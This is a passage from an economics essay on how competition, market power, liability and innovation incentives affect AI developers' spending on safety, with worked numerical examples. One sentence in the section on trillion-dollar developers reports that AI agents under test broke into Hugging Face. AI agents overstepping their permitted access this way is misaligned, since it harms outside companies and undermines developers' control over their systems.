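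Garages that test only their owner's fleet, such as a city's or a university's vehicles, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. This suggests that higher pass rates do not simply reflect cleaner cars in busy areas or garages learning from one another. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom change garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially likely to become more lenient when they faced competition.

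Garages cheated to keep customers. Motorists whose car failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth more than $2,000 a year. Still, competition probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older type of test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models that also link fiercer competition, in this case among carmakers, to more cheating on emissions.

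Competition made English hospitals safer after 2006 but made vehicle inspections at New York garages laxer, though prices were fixed in both cases. The results differed because patients wanted to survive, while motorists wanted their cars to pass. Competition gives paying customers more of what they want, so it worsens safety when they want lax checks. It can also worsen safety when customers can compare prices more easily than quality, as it did under the hospitals' earlier contracts.

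### What AI customers ask for

Google's gains on OpenRouter and Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggest that AI customers can switch quickly. But this doesn't show that safety attracts them, and their fast adoption of new models suggests that capability matters a great deal.

Business clients are the buyers most likely to reward safety. A bank that puts an AI agent in charge of customers' accounts will suffer if the agent sends money to the wrong person, so it has reason to test competing models and pay more for the reliable one. But its position partly resembles that of the English health authorities in the 1990s, because it knows exactly what each model costs per token, while a failure that happens once in ten million transactions may not appear in any test it can run. With prices already falling fast, a developer may find it easier to win the bank's business with a discount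 than with better protection against rare failures.

Consumers notice wrong answers and insulting replies, so competition should push developers to fix both. But they can't easily tell whether a model would resist a determined attempt to misuse it, and most would gain little if it did, since the likely victims of misuse are strangers.

Users who want fewer refusals are in the same position as the motorist. A programmer whose harmless request sets off a cybersecurity filter can try another developer's model within a minute, and so can a criminal whose harmful request is blocked. The developer loses business in both cases and may not know which kind of customer it has lost. Daniela Amodei may be right that no one asks for a less safe product, but customers can ask for fewer refusals without thinking of this as asking for less safety. A developer can address some of these complaints by making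 its filters more accurate, which would satisfy the programmer without helping the criminal. But loosening the filters is cheaper, and developers will be more tempted to do it when customers can leave more easily.

The same problem could affect outside auditors of AI safety if developers choose and pay them, as motorists choose and pay garages. Companies that issue bonds similarly pay the agencies that rate them. Bennett and colleagues cite a finding that credit ratings became higher and less informative after a third large agency entered the market. More competition among auditors could therefore make AI audits more lenient, unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

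## Future profits as a reason to avoid accidents

Some faults in an AI agent show up only after a year of use, so a developer can spend less on safety now and still keep its customers for a while. It has a financial reason not to if it expects future profits that it would lose once buyers discovered the fault. Market power raises those future profits, so it might make a firm more careful.

### The premium that keeps a firm honest

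Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a firm that can secretly supply low quality at the price of high quality. They assumed that if the firm cheats, every customer knows by the next period and never again buys any of its products that can't be inspected first. Even with this harsh punishment, the firm cheats if its price only just covers the cost of high quality, because it earns no profit from honest sales and so loses nothing when they stop. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality, so the better product disappears even if they would have paid its full cost. To keep the firm honest, the price must include a premium over cost that the firm would lose by cheating.

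To find the smallest premium that works, let m be the premium on each customer per year, s the yearly saving from poor quality, r the interest rate and T the number of years before customers find out. An honest firm earns m every year. A cheating firm earns m + s for T years and nothing afterwards. In present value, with the first payment today, the two strategies yield

honest: m × (1 + r)/r

cheating: (m + s) × (1 + r)/r × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T].

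Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

m ≥ ((1 + r)^T − 1) × s.

Suppose poor quality saves a firm $20 per customer per year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If customers find out after one year, the premium must be at least $2 a year to deter cheating, because $20 today is worth as much as $2 a year for ever. The minimum rises to $12.20 if they take five years and to about $32 if they take ten, which is more than the firm saves each year by cheating.

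A premium of this kind doesn't require a monopoly. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats it as the return on an investment in reputation. A new firm has to supply high quality while customers who don't know it yet pay only the low-quality price. In the one-year example, the firm loses $20 per customer at first and then earns $2 a year, which is worth $20 at 10 per cent interest. Free entry therefore holds the premium at the minimum needed to stop firms from cutting quality. Klein and Leffler similarly argued that firms compete the premium away by spending it on assets that are worthless outside the firm, such as advertising for the brand. The firm breaks even over its lifetime, but once it has spent the money, it would lose future premiums by cutting quality.

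Buyers may never discover some faults. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working paper behind Shapiro's 1983 article, mentions safety features as something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If customers have a chance d of noticing the fault each year, the necessary premium is r × s/d. With the numbers above, it is $20 when d is 10 per cent and $200 when d is 1 per cent. The second figure is ten times the saving the firm would have to forgo, and hardly any firm earns a margin that large. Users of a chatbot may notice invented facts within a week, and a premium of about four cents a year would then be enough. Future profit can therefore discourage errors that customers discover quickly, even where margins are thin, but it is a weak safeguard against faults that surface late or never.

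Regulation can partly replace the premium. A minimum standard that bans the worst shortcuts reduces what a firm can save by cheating. If it cuts the saving from $20 to $10, the five-year premium falls from $12.20 to $6.10. Shapiro notes that such a standard also hurts buyers who would have preferred a cheaper, lower-quality product.

### Thin margins and easy exits

Shapiro's result depends on customers refusing to trust a firm that charges less than the premium price. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argued that rational customers might trust it. Cheating saves the firm $20 per customer whatever price it charges this year, and the firm stays honest because of the profit it expects in later years. A firm that cuts its price now and expects to charge the full premium later therefore still has a reason to supply good quality now. Customers can work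 this out, so they switch to it. If enough of them stay, the price cut is profitable. But every other firm can do the same, so competition may eliminate the premium that was supposed to keep them all honest.

Price cuts are less of a threat if customers leave as soon as another firm is cheaper. A firm that cuts its price to attract such customers can expect little future profit from them and would do better to cheat them, so they have no reason to believe its offer. Kranton's formula also implies that sudden popularity is dangerous. A firm that temporarily has twice its usual number of customers needs twice the usual premium, $4 instead of $2 in the one-year example, because it has more customers to cheat now than it would lose later. A developer whose new model briefly tops the rankings may be in this position.

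As a remedy, Kranton looked at how firms in an industry deal with one another. In Europe, professional associations can limit entry, set quality standards and punish members who break them, while US law mostly reserves such powers for the government. An association of AI developers might protect the premium without reducing the number of developers, but it might also use its powers to keep out a safer newcomer.

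Competition can also strengthen a firm's motive to avoid failures, by making it easier for disappointed customers to leave. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, started from Holmström's argument that a single seller's good reputation eventually weakens its motive to protect that reputation. Suppose a careful firm has a visible failure in 1 per cent of months and a careless one in 10 per cent, and customers at first think the seller is equally likely to be either. After 100 months without a failure, the odds that it is careful are almost 14,000 to 1. One failure reduces them only to about 1,400 to 1. Customers attribute the failure to bad luck and go on paying nearly the same price, so the firm loses little by being less careful. Customers who understand this won't expect it to stay careful in the first place.

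When a firm has rivals, a good record is not enough if customers can find a better one. In the equilibrium that Hörner analyses, customers leave after a single bad experience because they can find a firm that has never disappointed its customers. The threat of losing them keeps capable firms working hard, and firms with longer clean records can charge more. But bad luck can also ruin a careful firm. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failure each month, it has about a 30 per cent chance of losing all its customers within three years. Hörner's model also has equilibria in which customers forgive a failure in return for a lower price.

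Market power gives a firm more to lose from each departing customer, but fewer customers may depart. Suppose customers learn of a fault after one year and only a fraction f of them leave. The premium needed to deter cheating in the example becomes $2/f. A monopolist that would lose 10 per cent of its customers needs a premium of $20, while a competitor that would lose 80 per cent needs only $2.50. If the monopolist earns a premium of $15 and the competitor earns $5, the monopolist cheats and the competitor doesn't. The competitor would cheat too if price competition pushed its premium below $2.50.

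### When an accident closes the firm

Customers' reactions matter less if an accident closes the firm at once, through lawsuits or a government ban. The firm then loses its continuation value, V, and pays damages, D, out of whatever else it owns. If skipping a precaution saves c and raises the chance of such an accident by Δp, taking the precaution pays when

Δp × (V + D) > c.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and skipping it would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that ruins the firm. Taking the precaution would reduce expected losses by $1.4 billion for a firm with $1.4 trillion to lose, but by only $300 million for a firm with $300 billion to lose, so only the larger firm would take it. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, the public would gain from the precaution at any cost below $10 billion, but the larger firm would reject it if it cost more than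 $1.4 billion.

The gap exists because even a firm this large is judgment-proof against the largest accidents, meaning it could not pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer's shareholders could also leave some of the loss to its suppliers. If Anthropic closed, for example, its suppliers of computing power could not make its shareholders pay the rest of what the company had promised them.

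In Shavell's model, the public wants to minimise x + p(x) × H, where x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and H the harm. A firm that cares only about profit minimises x + p(x) × W, where W is the most it can lose. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion accident is 1 per cent without any care and halves with every $1.4 billion spent.

| Most the firm can lose | Spending on care | Chance of the accident |
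|---|---|---|
| $200 billion or less | nothing | 1% |
| $300 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.67% |
| $1.4 trillion | $3.9 billion | 0.14% |
| $2.8 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.07% |
| $10 trillion (the full harm) | $7.8 billion | 0.02% |

On these invented numbers, the case for consolidation is fairly strong. Two independent firms with $1.4 trillion each to lose spend a total of $7.8 billion on safety, and the chance that at least one of them has an accident is about 0.29 per cent. If they merge, keep one model and together have $2.8 trillion to lose, they spend only $5.3 billion, but the chance of an accident falls to 0.07 per cent. Even if an accident at the merged firm did twice the damage, the expected harm would fall by about half. The merged firm would still run more than three times the risk that the public would choose.

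Courts could close more of the gap by replacing strict liability with a negligence rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. If lawsuits were the only threat, a firm with about $3.7 trillion to lose would spend $7.8 billion on care if the standard required it, but only $5.8 billion under strict liability. To apply the rule to frontier AI, courts would need to know how much care is enough, which even the developers may not know.

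Insurance is unattractive to a firm that can't pay for the harm it might do. Shavell calculates that if a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require firms to buy insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that these rules may exclude firms with few assets, and that compulsory insurance weakens the motive for care when insurers can't observe how careful a firm is. A minimum asset rule for AI could therefore by itself cause consolidation, since only the richest developers would satisfy it.

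### Evidence from banks and airlines

Economists have tested the link between future profits and risk mostly on banks. In the United States, the government insures deposits, and for decades it charged banks a fee that did not depend on how much risk they took. Depositors had little reason to monitor their bank, and a bank that took large risks kept the gains, while the insurer covered much of the losses. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s.

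*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that banks took more risk as competition increased because they had less to lose by failing. Restrictions on competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, valuable, and a bank that failed lost it. As charters lost value, banks made riskier loans and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. An earlier working paper, Keeley (1988), tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Banks with more market power, measured by the ratio of market value to book value, held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing, which suggests that lenders considered them safer. But this correlation alone doesn't show that market power made banks safer, because good management could make a bank both valuable and safe.

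Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, modelled how future profits discourage banks from gambling. A bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble, and it gambles if the immediate gain exceeds the chance of failure times its future profits. Competition for deposits raises the interest that banks pay and so lowers those future profits. Forcing a bank to hold more capital discourages gambling by putting more of its owners' money at risk, but capital is expensive to hold, so the requirement also lowers future profits and partly offsets this effect. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz therefore favoured adding a ceiling on deposit interest rates, which protects banks' profits. An expensive safety rule for AI developers could similarly weaken their incentive to avoid accidents if it made staying in business less valuable.

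Market power can make banks more likely to fail because of how it affects borrowers. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the evidence on competition and risk to be "mixed" and described a mechanism that earlier models had left out. Banks in a concentrated market use their market power to charge more for loans. Borrowers who pay more interest keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they choose riskier ones, and more of them default.

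*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) added that higher interest rates also bring in more money from borrowers who repay, which absorbs losses from those who don't. With both effects in the model, the risk of bank failure generally follows a U-shape, falling as a monopoly gives way to a few competitors and rising again when there are many. In this model, a merger would make banks safer in a crowded market and more dangerous in a concentrated one. The frontier AI market already has few firms, so the analogy would favour keeping them separate over letting them merge.

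Later work by Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò (2007) found no trade-off between competition and stability, and banks facing more competition seemed more willing to lend. Researchers still disagree, partly because they measure different things. A bank's charter value, market share and profit margin can each change without the others changing, and a bank with risky loans need not fail if it holds plenty of capital.

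An AI developer's clients could respond to high prices much as borrowers respond to high interest rates. A travel agency that pays a dominant developer most of what it earns from a chatbot has less future profit to protect, so it might save money by having fewer employees check the chatbot's answers. The developer could become more careful while its clients become less careful, and a study of the developer alone would miss the change in its clients.

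Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This may be because firms with more to lose take more care. A simpler explanation is that airlines short of cash postpone maintenance or hire less experienced crews, in which case current income matters more than future profit. A profitable airline also does not necessarily have market power. US airlines' accident rates kept falling after Congress ended most control of fares and routes in 1978, although a strong effect of profit might have caused a general decline in safety as competition increased. Better aircraft and continued safety regulation may have hidden a smaller effect.

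### Trillion-dollar developers

Frontier developers already have a great deal to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI are each valued at about $1.2 trillion, so the owners of either would gain from spending up to $1.2 billion on any measure that cut the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points. This holds even for a developer that is still making losses. Klein and Leffler's distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable costs helps explain why. A developer can't recover what it spent on training, so as long as it charges more than the cost of running the model, losing customers leaves it worse off even if it has never made an overall profit. But models age within months, so most of the profit at stake has to come from the brand and from models that don't exist yet.

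A developer can also lose most of its value without an accident. If investors decided that free models would keep prices near cost, its value might fall from $1.2 trillion to $100 billion, and its owners would then pay at most $100 million for the same reduction in risk. The developer would be most reckless when it was about to fail, because its owners would have little left to lose and might hope that a hurried release could save it. When a market consolidates because weak firms fail, there is therefore a dangerous period before each firm exits, which a timely merger could avoid.

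Impatient investors weaken the incentive too. If they demand a return of 30 per cent a year rather than 10 from a risky young company, the premium needed to deter a $20 saving that stays hidden for five years rises from $12.20 to about $54. Managers who expect to sell their shares before a fault is discovered have even less reason to care about it.

The prospect of large future profits does little to make a developer slow down when it has rivals. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1.2 billion to a firm valued at $1.2 trillion. If losing customers during the delay would reduce the firm's value by 0.5 per cent, or $6 billion, it would not wait. Doubling the firm's value would double both amounts and leave the decision unchanged. High valuations therefore do more to encourage spending on precautions than to encourage delay.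 A rival's accident could also destroy the firm's value if governments responded by shutting down the whole industry, and the firm could not prevent that by testing its own models.

Owners also have less to fear if they expect a public rescue, much as deposit insurance reduced the cost of gambling for banks' creditors. A developer worth $1.4 trillion that expects a 50 per cent chance of rescue acts as if it had $700 billion to lose, and the $1 billion precaution no longer pays. Consolidation could make a rescue more likely, because a government can let one of several developers close but might have to save the only one it has. The owners of a $1.4 trillion firm with a 20 per cent chance of rescue have $1.12 trillion at stake, while those of a $2.8 trillion monopolist with an 80 per cent chance have only $560 billion. The government could preserve the incentive by keeping the company's models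 running while wiping out its shareholders.

No developer has visibly lost customers or value because of the incidents of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Parekh's later figure of $1.2 trillion is lower, but still well above the March valuation. OpenAI's annualised revenue also seems to have grown, from just over $40 billion in August, according to The Business Times, to about $70 billion on Parekh's figures. OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack, and investors may have been responding to better models released in the same months. The attack also did little damage compared with OpenAI's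 value, and its immediate victim was another company, so most of OpenAI's customers had no losses of their own to punish OpenAI for.

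## Who gains more from a new safety technique, a monopolist or a challenger

A precaution that costs too much today may be worth taking once research makes it cheaper. In the earlier example, the firm with $300 billion to lose turned down a $1 billion precaution, but it would accept the same precaution at $200 million. Market structure can therefore affect safety by changing firms' incentive to look for cheaper methods.

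Here, a new safety technique means one that makes a given level of safety cheaper. Suppose an AI developer spends $60 on each unit of service, of which $20 pays for checks that stop its model from leaking customers' data. A new technique gives the same protection for $10, so the unit cost falls to $50. Any developer that already runs the checks would want it. Other safeguards only add cost. If an extra check against misuse raised the unit cost from $60 to $65 and no buyer cared about it, a firm in a price war would lose its customers by adopting it, and a monopolist would lose some of its profit. Theories of innovation help to explain who would pay to develop the cheaper technique, but not who would adopt the extra check.

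### Schumpeter's large firm

Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), called big business the most powerful engine of economic progress. He thought restricting output to keep prices high could be an effective way to raise money for investment, and he observed that a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it can afford one. Protection from rivals also lets a firm keep the returns on its investment. Schumpeter compared this protection to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster, and argued that perhaps no firm would pay to open up a new field if competitors could enter it at once.

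Schumpeter's examples include the Aluminum Company of America, which was the only American aluminium producer for decades. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of aluminium fell by more than 90 per cent after adjusting for inflation, and output rose from 30 tons to 103,400. The record is impressive, but Schumpeter had no competitive American aluminium industry to compare it with, and he conceded that economists can't run the experiment that would settle such questions.

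Schumpeter's dominant firm keeps its position only by staying alert, because a new product or method could destroy its market. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, studied a monopolist that faces no such threat.

### The profit a monopolist already has

Suppose buyers purchase 100 − P million units at a price of P dollars over the technique's useful life. A monopolist with unit cost c earns the most by selling (100 − c)/2 million units, for a profit of ((100 − c)/2)² million dollars. At a unit cost of $60, it sells 20 million units at $80 each and earns $400 million. If the technique lowers the unit cost to $50, the monopolist sells 25 million units at $75 each and earns $625 million, so the technique is worth $225 million to it.

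Now suppose many firms compete and the price equals the old cost of $60. They sell 40 million units and earn no rent. An innovator with a patent can license the technique to all of them for $10 a unit. If it charged more, they would go back to the old method. The innovator collects $400 million, and the price stays at $60.

The monopolist ends up with the larger profit but gains only $225 million, because it was already earning $400 million. The innovator in the competitive market gains $400 million in royalties, which equals the monopolist's old profit only by coincidence. If the technique costs $300 million to develop, the innovator develops it and the monopolist doesn't. Economists now call this the replacement effect. Schumpeter had denied that a profit-seeking firm would suppress a better method just to protect machines it had already paid for. Arrow's argument is compatible with that,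 because his monopolist adopts any technique that costs less than $225 million to develop, though it has less reason than the innovator to look for one.

Even the innovator in a competitive market gains less than society could. If every buyer could buy the service at its new cost of $50, sales would rise to 50 million units and buyers would gain $450 million. The technique would then be worth developing at a cost of $420 million, yet no private firm would pay that much. These figures also leave out any benefit to outsiders.

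Arrow accepted one argument in the monopolist's favor, that it may find it easier to keep the benefits of its research, but he insisted on weighing this advantage against the profit it already earns. He also limited his claim to monopolists that no newcomer can challenge. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition if other firms could enter with their own innovations. A dominant AI developer would fit Arrow's description only if other firms could no longer develop new techniques.

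### Outbidding the challenger

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) models a monopolist and a challenger competing for an innovation. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) likens this model to an auction. In the model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win and receives a perfect patent.

If the challenger wins in the example, it charges just under $60, takes all the customers and earns about $400 million. The incumbent, whose cost is still $60, earns nothing. Because it would lose the $400 million it earns today if the challenger won, the incumbent compares the $625 million from winning with zero, and it will pay more than the challenger can afford. After spending slightly over $400 million to win, it keeps about $225 million, which is less than it earned before the challenger appeared but more than it would earn by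 losing.

The incumbent wins because a monopolist can earn more than two competing sellers can earn combined. The threat of competition leads it to pay for a technique it would not otherwise have developed at that cost, but customers then pay $75 instead of the $60 they would have paid if the challenger had won.

Ceccagnoli tested a related strategy, in which firms patent substitutes for existing technologies before potential competitors can. The strategy raised the returns to research most clearly for incumbents that had more market power or faced a threat of entry. This supports the claim that preemption pays, but a firm can profit from blocking a substitute without ever using it. For example, a developer might buy a rival approach to data protection and never use it.

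Preemption is less likely if the winner can sell its patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the firm better at research then wins. Suppose the challenger would sell the technique to the incumbent for $500 million. Winning is then worth $500 million to each firm, because the challenger would receive that amount and the incumbent would avoid paying it. The same holds at any price they agree on, so the firm with the lower research cost can outbid the other. The incumbent may still end up as the only seller, unless competition authorities block the sale.

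The frontier AI market has several firms, which changes the calculation again. Suppose two developers with a unit cost of $60 share the market, and each chooses how much to sell without starting a price war. If one gets exclusive use of the technique, it earns $400 million and the other earns $100 million. Each would therefore pay up to $300 million to be the one that gets it. If they merged and faced no outside threat, the merged firm would pay at most $225 million. In this example, consolidation weakens the incentive, though by less than Arrow's comparison with a fully competitive market suggests.

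Which of several unequal firms would pay the most for a cheaper process depends on how hard they compete. Gilbert cites work by Boone showing that the most efficient firm values it most when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm does when competition is weak. The steep fall in AI prices suggests aggressive competition, in which case the firm with the lowest costs would value the process most.

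### When nobody can be sure of winning

Research can fail even when a firm spends heavily on it. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled this uncertainty and reached the opposite conclusion to Gilbert and Newbery. In her model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and is less likely to win the patent.

The incumbent goes on earning its old profit for as long as nobody succeeds. Research that brings the discovery forward also brings forward the end of that profit, whereas the challenger has nothing to lose. A simplified calculation shows how this affects the example. Let p be the chance that the challenger will obtain the technique if the incumbent doesn't. Without the technique, the incumbent can then expect (1 − p) × $400 million, so obtaining it is worth

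625 − 400 × (1 − p) = 225 + 400p

in millions of dollars. When p is 0, this is Arrow's $225 million. When p is 1, it is the $625 million of the bidding model. The challenger gains $400 million by succeeding, so the incumbent has more to gain only if p is above about 44 per cent.

The size of the improvement matters as well. In the table, gains are in millions of dollars.

| New unit cost | Challenger's gain | Incumbent's gain if the challenger would fail | Incumbent's gain if the challenger would succeed | Incumbent gains more if p is above |
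|---|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | 40 | 20 | 420 | 5% |
| $50 | 400 | 225 | 625 | 44% |
| $10 | 2,025 | 1,625 | 2,025 | never |

With a cost of $10, a monopolist would charge $55, which is less than the old method's $60 cost. The old method therefore doesn't limit the price, and the challenger can earn as much from the technique as the incumbent could. Arrow called such an improvement drastic. The incumbent still has its old profit to lose, so its incentive to get the technique is never stronger than the challenger's. With a cost of $59, the technique is worth little in itself, but a rival that had it could take the whole market, and even a small risk of that gives the incumbent the stronger incentive.

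The calculation treats p as fixed, although in a real contest each firm's effort depends on the other's. Gilbert's survey still supports the same conclusion. Reinganum's result holds for drastic innovations and some lesser ones, but Gilbert easily constructed cases in which the incumbent invested more than twice as much as the entrant when the new technology was a close substitute for the old. A dominant developer might therefore work hard to make its existing checks slightly cheaper, but leave others to develop a radically cheaper way of making models safe.

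In Reinganum's model, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, but past research can also matter. If a firm that accumulates enough experience is nearly certain to succeed, a leader can get so far ahead that its rivals give up, and it then has no need to hurry. If success remains uncertain, a leader may instead do less research and rely on what it already knows, while the firms behind it work harder to catch up.

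### Spreading the cost over more sales

Arrow's innovator earns $400 million because it can license the technique to the whole industry. It might not be able to, perhaps because licensees would learn the method and stop paying. In that case, if eight equal firms sell 5 million units each and none can grow quickly, a firm that develops the technique saves $10 per unit, or $50 million. The monopolist gains more, $225 million. About $200 million of that comes from the 20 million units it already sells, and the rest from additional sales.

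Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, illustrates this advantage with carmakers. A process that saves $1 per car is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, used such cost spreading to explain why larger firms within an industry do more research but get less out of each dollar. A large firm can profitably take on projects that a small one has to reject, and these extra projects lower its average return. Many economists had concluded from this pattern that size brings no advantage in research.

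The advantage applies mainly to improvements that a firm uses itself. In a companion paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) proposed that firms find it harder to sell a new production process than a new product, and that a better process brings them less growth. The return on process research therefore depends more on how much the firm already sells. Gilbert found modest support in the empirical literature for the idea that process research pays better at large firms. He found little evidence that monopoly promotes product innovation, and some evidence that competition does.

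Firm size seems to explain little about the share of revenue a firm spends on research. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, found that firm size and business unit size together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation, while differences between industries accounted for nearly half. This doesn't refute cost spreading, since a firm that sells twice as much and spends twice as much on research still spends the same share of its revenue on it. But it weakens the case for mergers, because if two developers each spend 5 per cent of their revenue on research and the merged firm does too, total spending rises only if revenue does.

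A large seller gains more from a technique that makes each answer cheaper to check, because it can spread the cost of developing the technique over more answers. Testing before release, however, is a cost per model. A technique that halves a $100 million testing programme saves $50 million whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If two developers each run such a programme, an inventor who can license the technique to both could collect nearly $100 million, while a monopolist with one model would save only $50 million.

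### Who can pay for the research

A firm may have good reason to develop a technique but lack the money. Arrow gave two reasons why outsiders hesitate to fund research. Insuring researchers against failure would weaken their motive to succeed, and a buyer can't judge an idea until it has seen it, but by then it has the idea without paying. A small company with a promising safety technique faces the second problem whenever it approaches a large developer.

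A large firm can avoid some of these difficulties by funding many projects from its own profits. If each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that every project fails is 90 per cent for a firm with one project but only about 0.5 per cent for a firm with fifty. Arrow described the large corporation as its own insurance company, though an imperfect one. Shareholders can also spread their risk by owning small stakes in many firms, but then the managers who make the decisions no longer receive the full reward for good ones.

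The leading AI developers do not appear to be short of money. A $1 billion research programme on safety would have used less than 1 per cent of the funds that Anthropic held when it filed to sell shares, although the company was running at a loss. This is consistent with Schumpeter's view that a few spectacular profits draw capital into less profitable firms too. He noted that about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s earned nothing or too little to justify the effort. By his reasoning, a policy that removed the prospect of rent could cut off this funding even though no developer had yet earned a monopoly profit.

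Funding could become scarce again if investors lost confidence. A developer with commitments as large as Anthropic's might then have to cut research sharply, and work that produces no revenue would be an obvious target. A firm with steady rents could continue its research. Abundant funding for the leading developers also does little for small safety companies, whose techniques a developer might want to buy but can't easily evaluate. Even at the leading developers, more money may not lead to more safety research if they are short of skilled researchers or of chips, which could otherwise train the next model.

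### Cheaper safety and more useful models

These arguments all assume that someone already pays for the protection the technique makes cheaper. Customers pay for checks against data leaks, so a cheaper check is worth money. But a cheaper way to screen for attempts to design a pathogen saves a developer nothing if no customer, court or regulator makes it do that screening. If a law required the screening, making it cheaper would save developers money, and the comparison between monopolist and challenger would apply.

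Lower cost does not by itself reduce harm. In the example, the monopolist keeps the same protection per unit and sells 25 million units instead of 20 million, so any remaining harm that grows in proportion to use rises by a quarter. The public becomes safer only if the developer spends some of the saving on better protection. The developer has a reason to do so if buyers want more protection at the lower price, or if liability makes it worthwhile.

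The preemption argument also requires that the winner can keep the technique to itself. An incumbent has no reason to pay $400 million to keep a method from a challenger that could read about it in a research paper or hire people who know it. If rivals can copy the technique freely, Arrow's innovator also loses its royalties, and firms with large sales of their own have the advantage instead.

Some techniques make a model more useful as well as safer. A method that stops an AI agent from misreading its instructions would prevent accidents and help the agent get more work done. If every buyer would pay $10 more for such a model and its cost stayed at $60, the gains would be the same as before, $225 million for a protected monopolist and $400 million for an innovator whose competitors still sold the old model. But buyers probably differ in how much they value reliability, so a monopolist can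 sell the improved model to those who value it most and the old one to everyone else. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's ranking. In one of its models, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to introduce the new product than a firm that would compete with the seller of the old one, provided the new product is better.

The challenger regains its advantage if the new product makes the old one obsolete, because the monopolist then gains nothing from selling both. AI models age fast enough that this will often be true of a company's most capable model. But developers also sell cheaper models for routine work, where an older method of preventing mistakes may be good enough. A dominant developer could profit from making its best model more reliable while leaving the cheaper one unchanged, much as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist would.

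## The inverted-U between competition and innovation

Arrow compared a monopoly with full competition, but most industries lie somewhere between the two, and rivals often differ in how advanced their technology is. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger, forming an upside-down U on a graph. If AI safety research followed the same curve, a merger between developers would increase that research in a highly competitive market and reduce it in one with little competition.

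### Level rivals and laggards

Each industry in the model has two firms. In a level industry, both have equally good technology. In the others, a leader is one technological step ahead of a laggard. An innovation moves a firm up one step and lowers its unit cost. The gap never exceeds one step, because the laggard automatically learns the leader's old technology whenever the leader innovates. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none.

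The leader earns a profit of π₁ and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms each earn (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ measures the strength of competition. Δ ranges from 1/2, when they collude perfectly and split the leader's profit, to 1, when they undercut each other until no profit is left.

Stronger competition lowers the current profit of a firm that is level with its rival, but not the profit it would earn as leader, so the firm has more to gain from pulling ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. It weakens the replacement effect by shrinking the existing profit that a successful innovation would replace. Stronger competition also leads a laggard to do less research, because catching up would only bring it level with the leader, and level firms now earn less. This is the discouragement effect, which Aghion and colleagues call Schumpeterian.

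A firm that moves up at an average rate of n steps a year spends n²/2 on research. A laggard also catches up by copying, at a rate of h, for free. Each firm raises n until the cost of a slightly higher rate equals the value of moving up a step. If firms care as much about future profits as present ones, their research rates are

level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀.

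A rise in Δ increases n₀, and a rise in n₀ reduces n₋₁. Competition also changes the mix of industries. Level firms pull apart sooner and laggards take longer to catch up, so more industries have a leader and a laggard. In the long run, as many industries become level each year as stop being level, and the total rate of innovation per industry is

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h).

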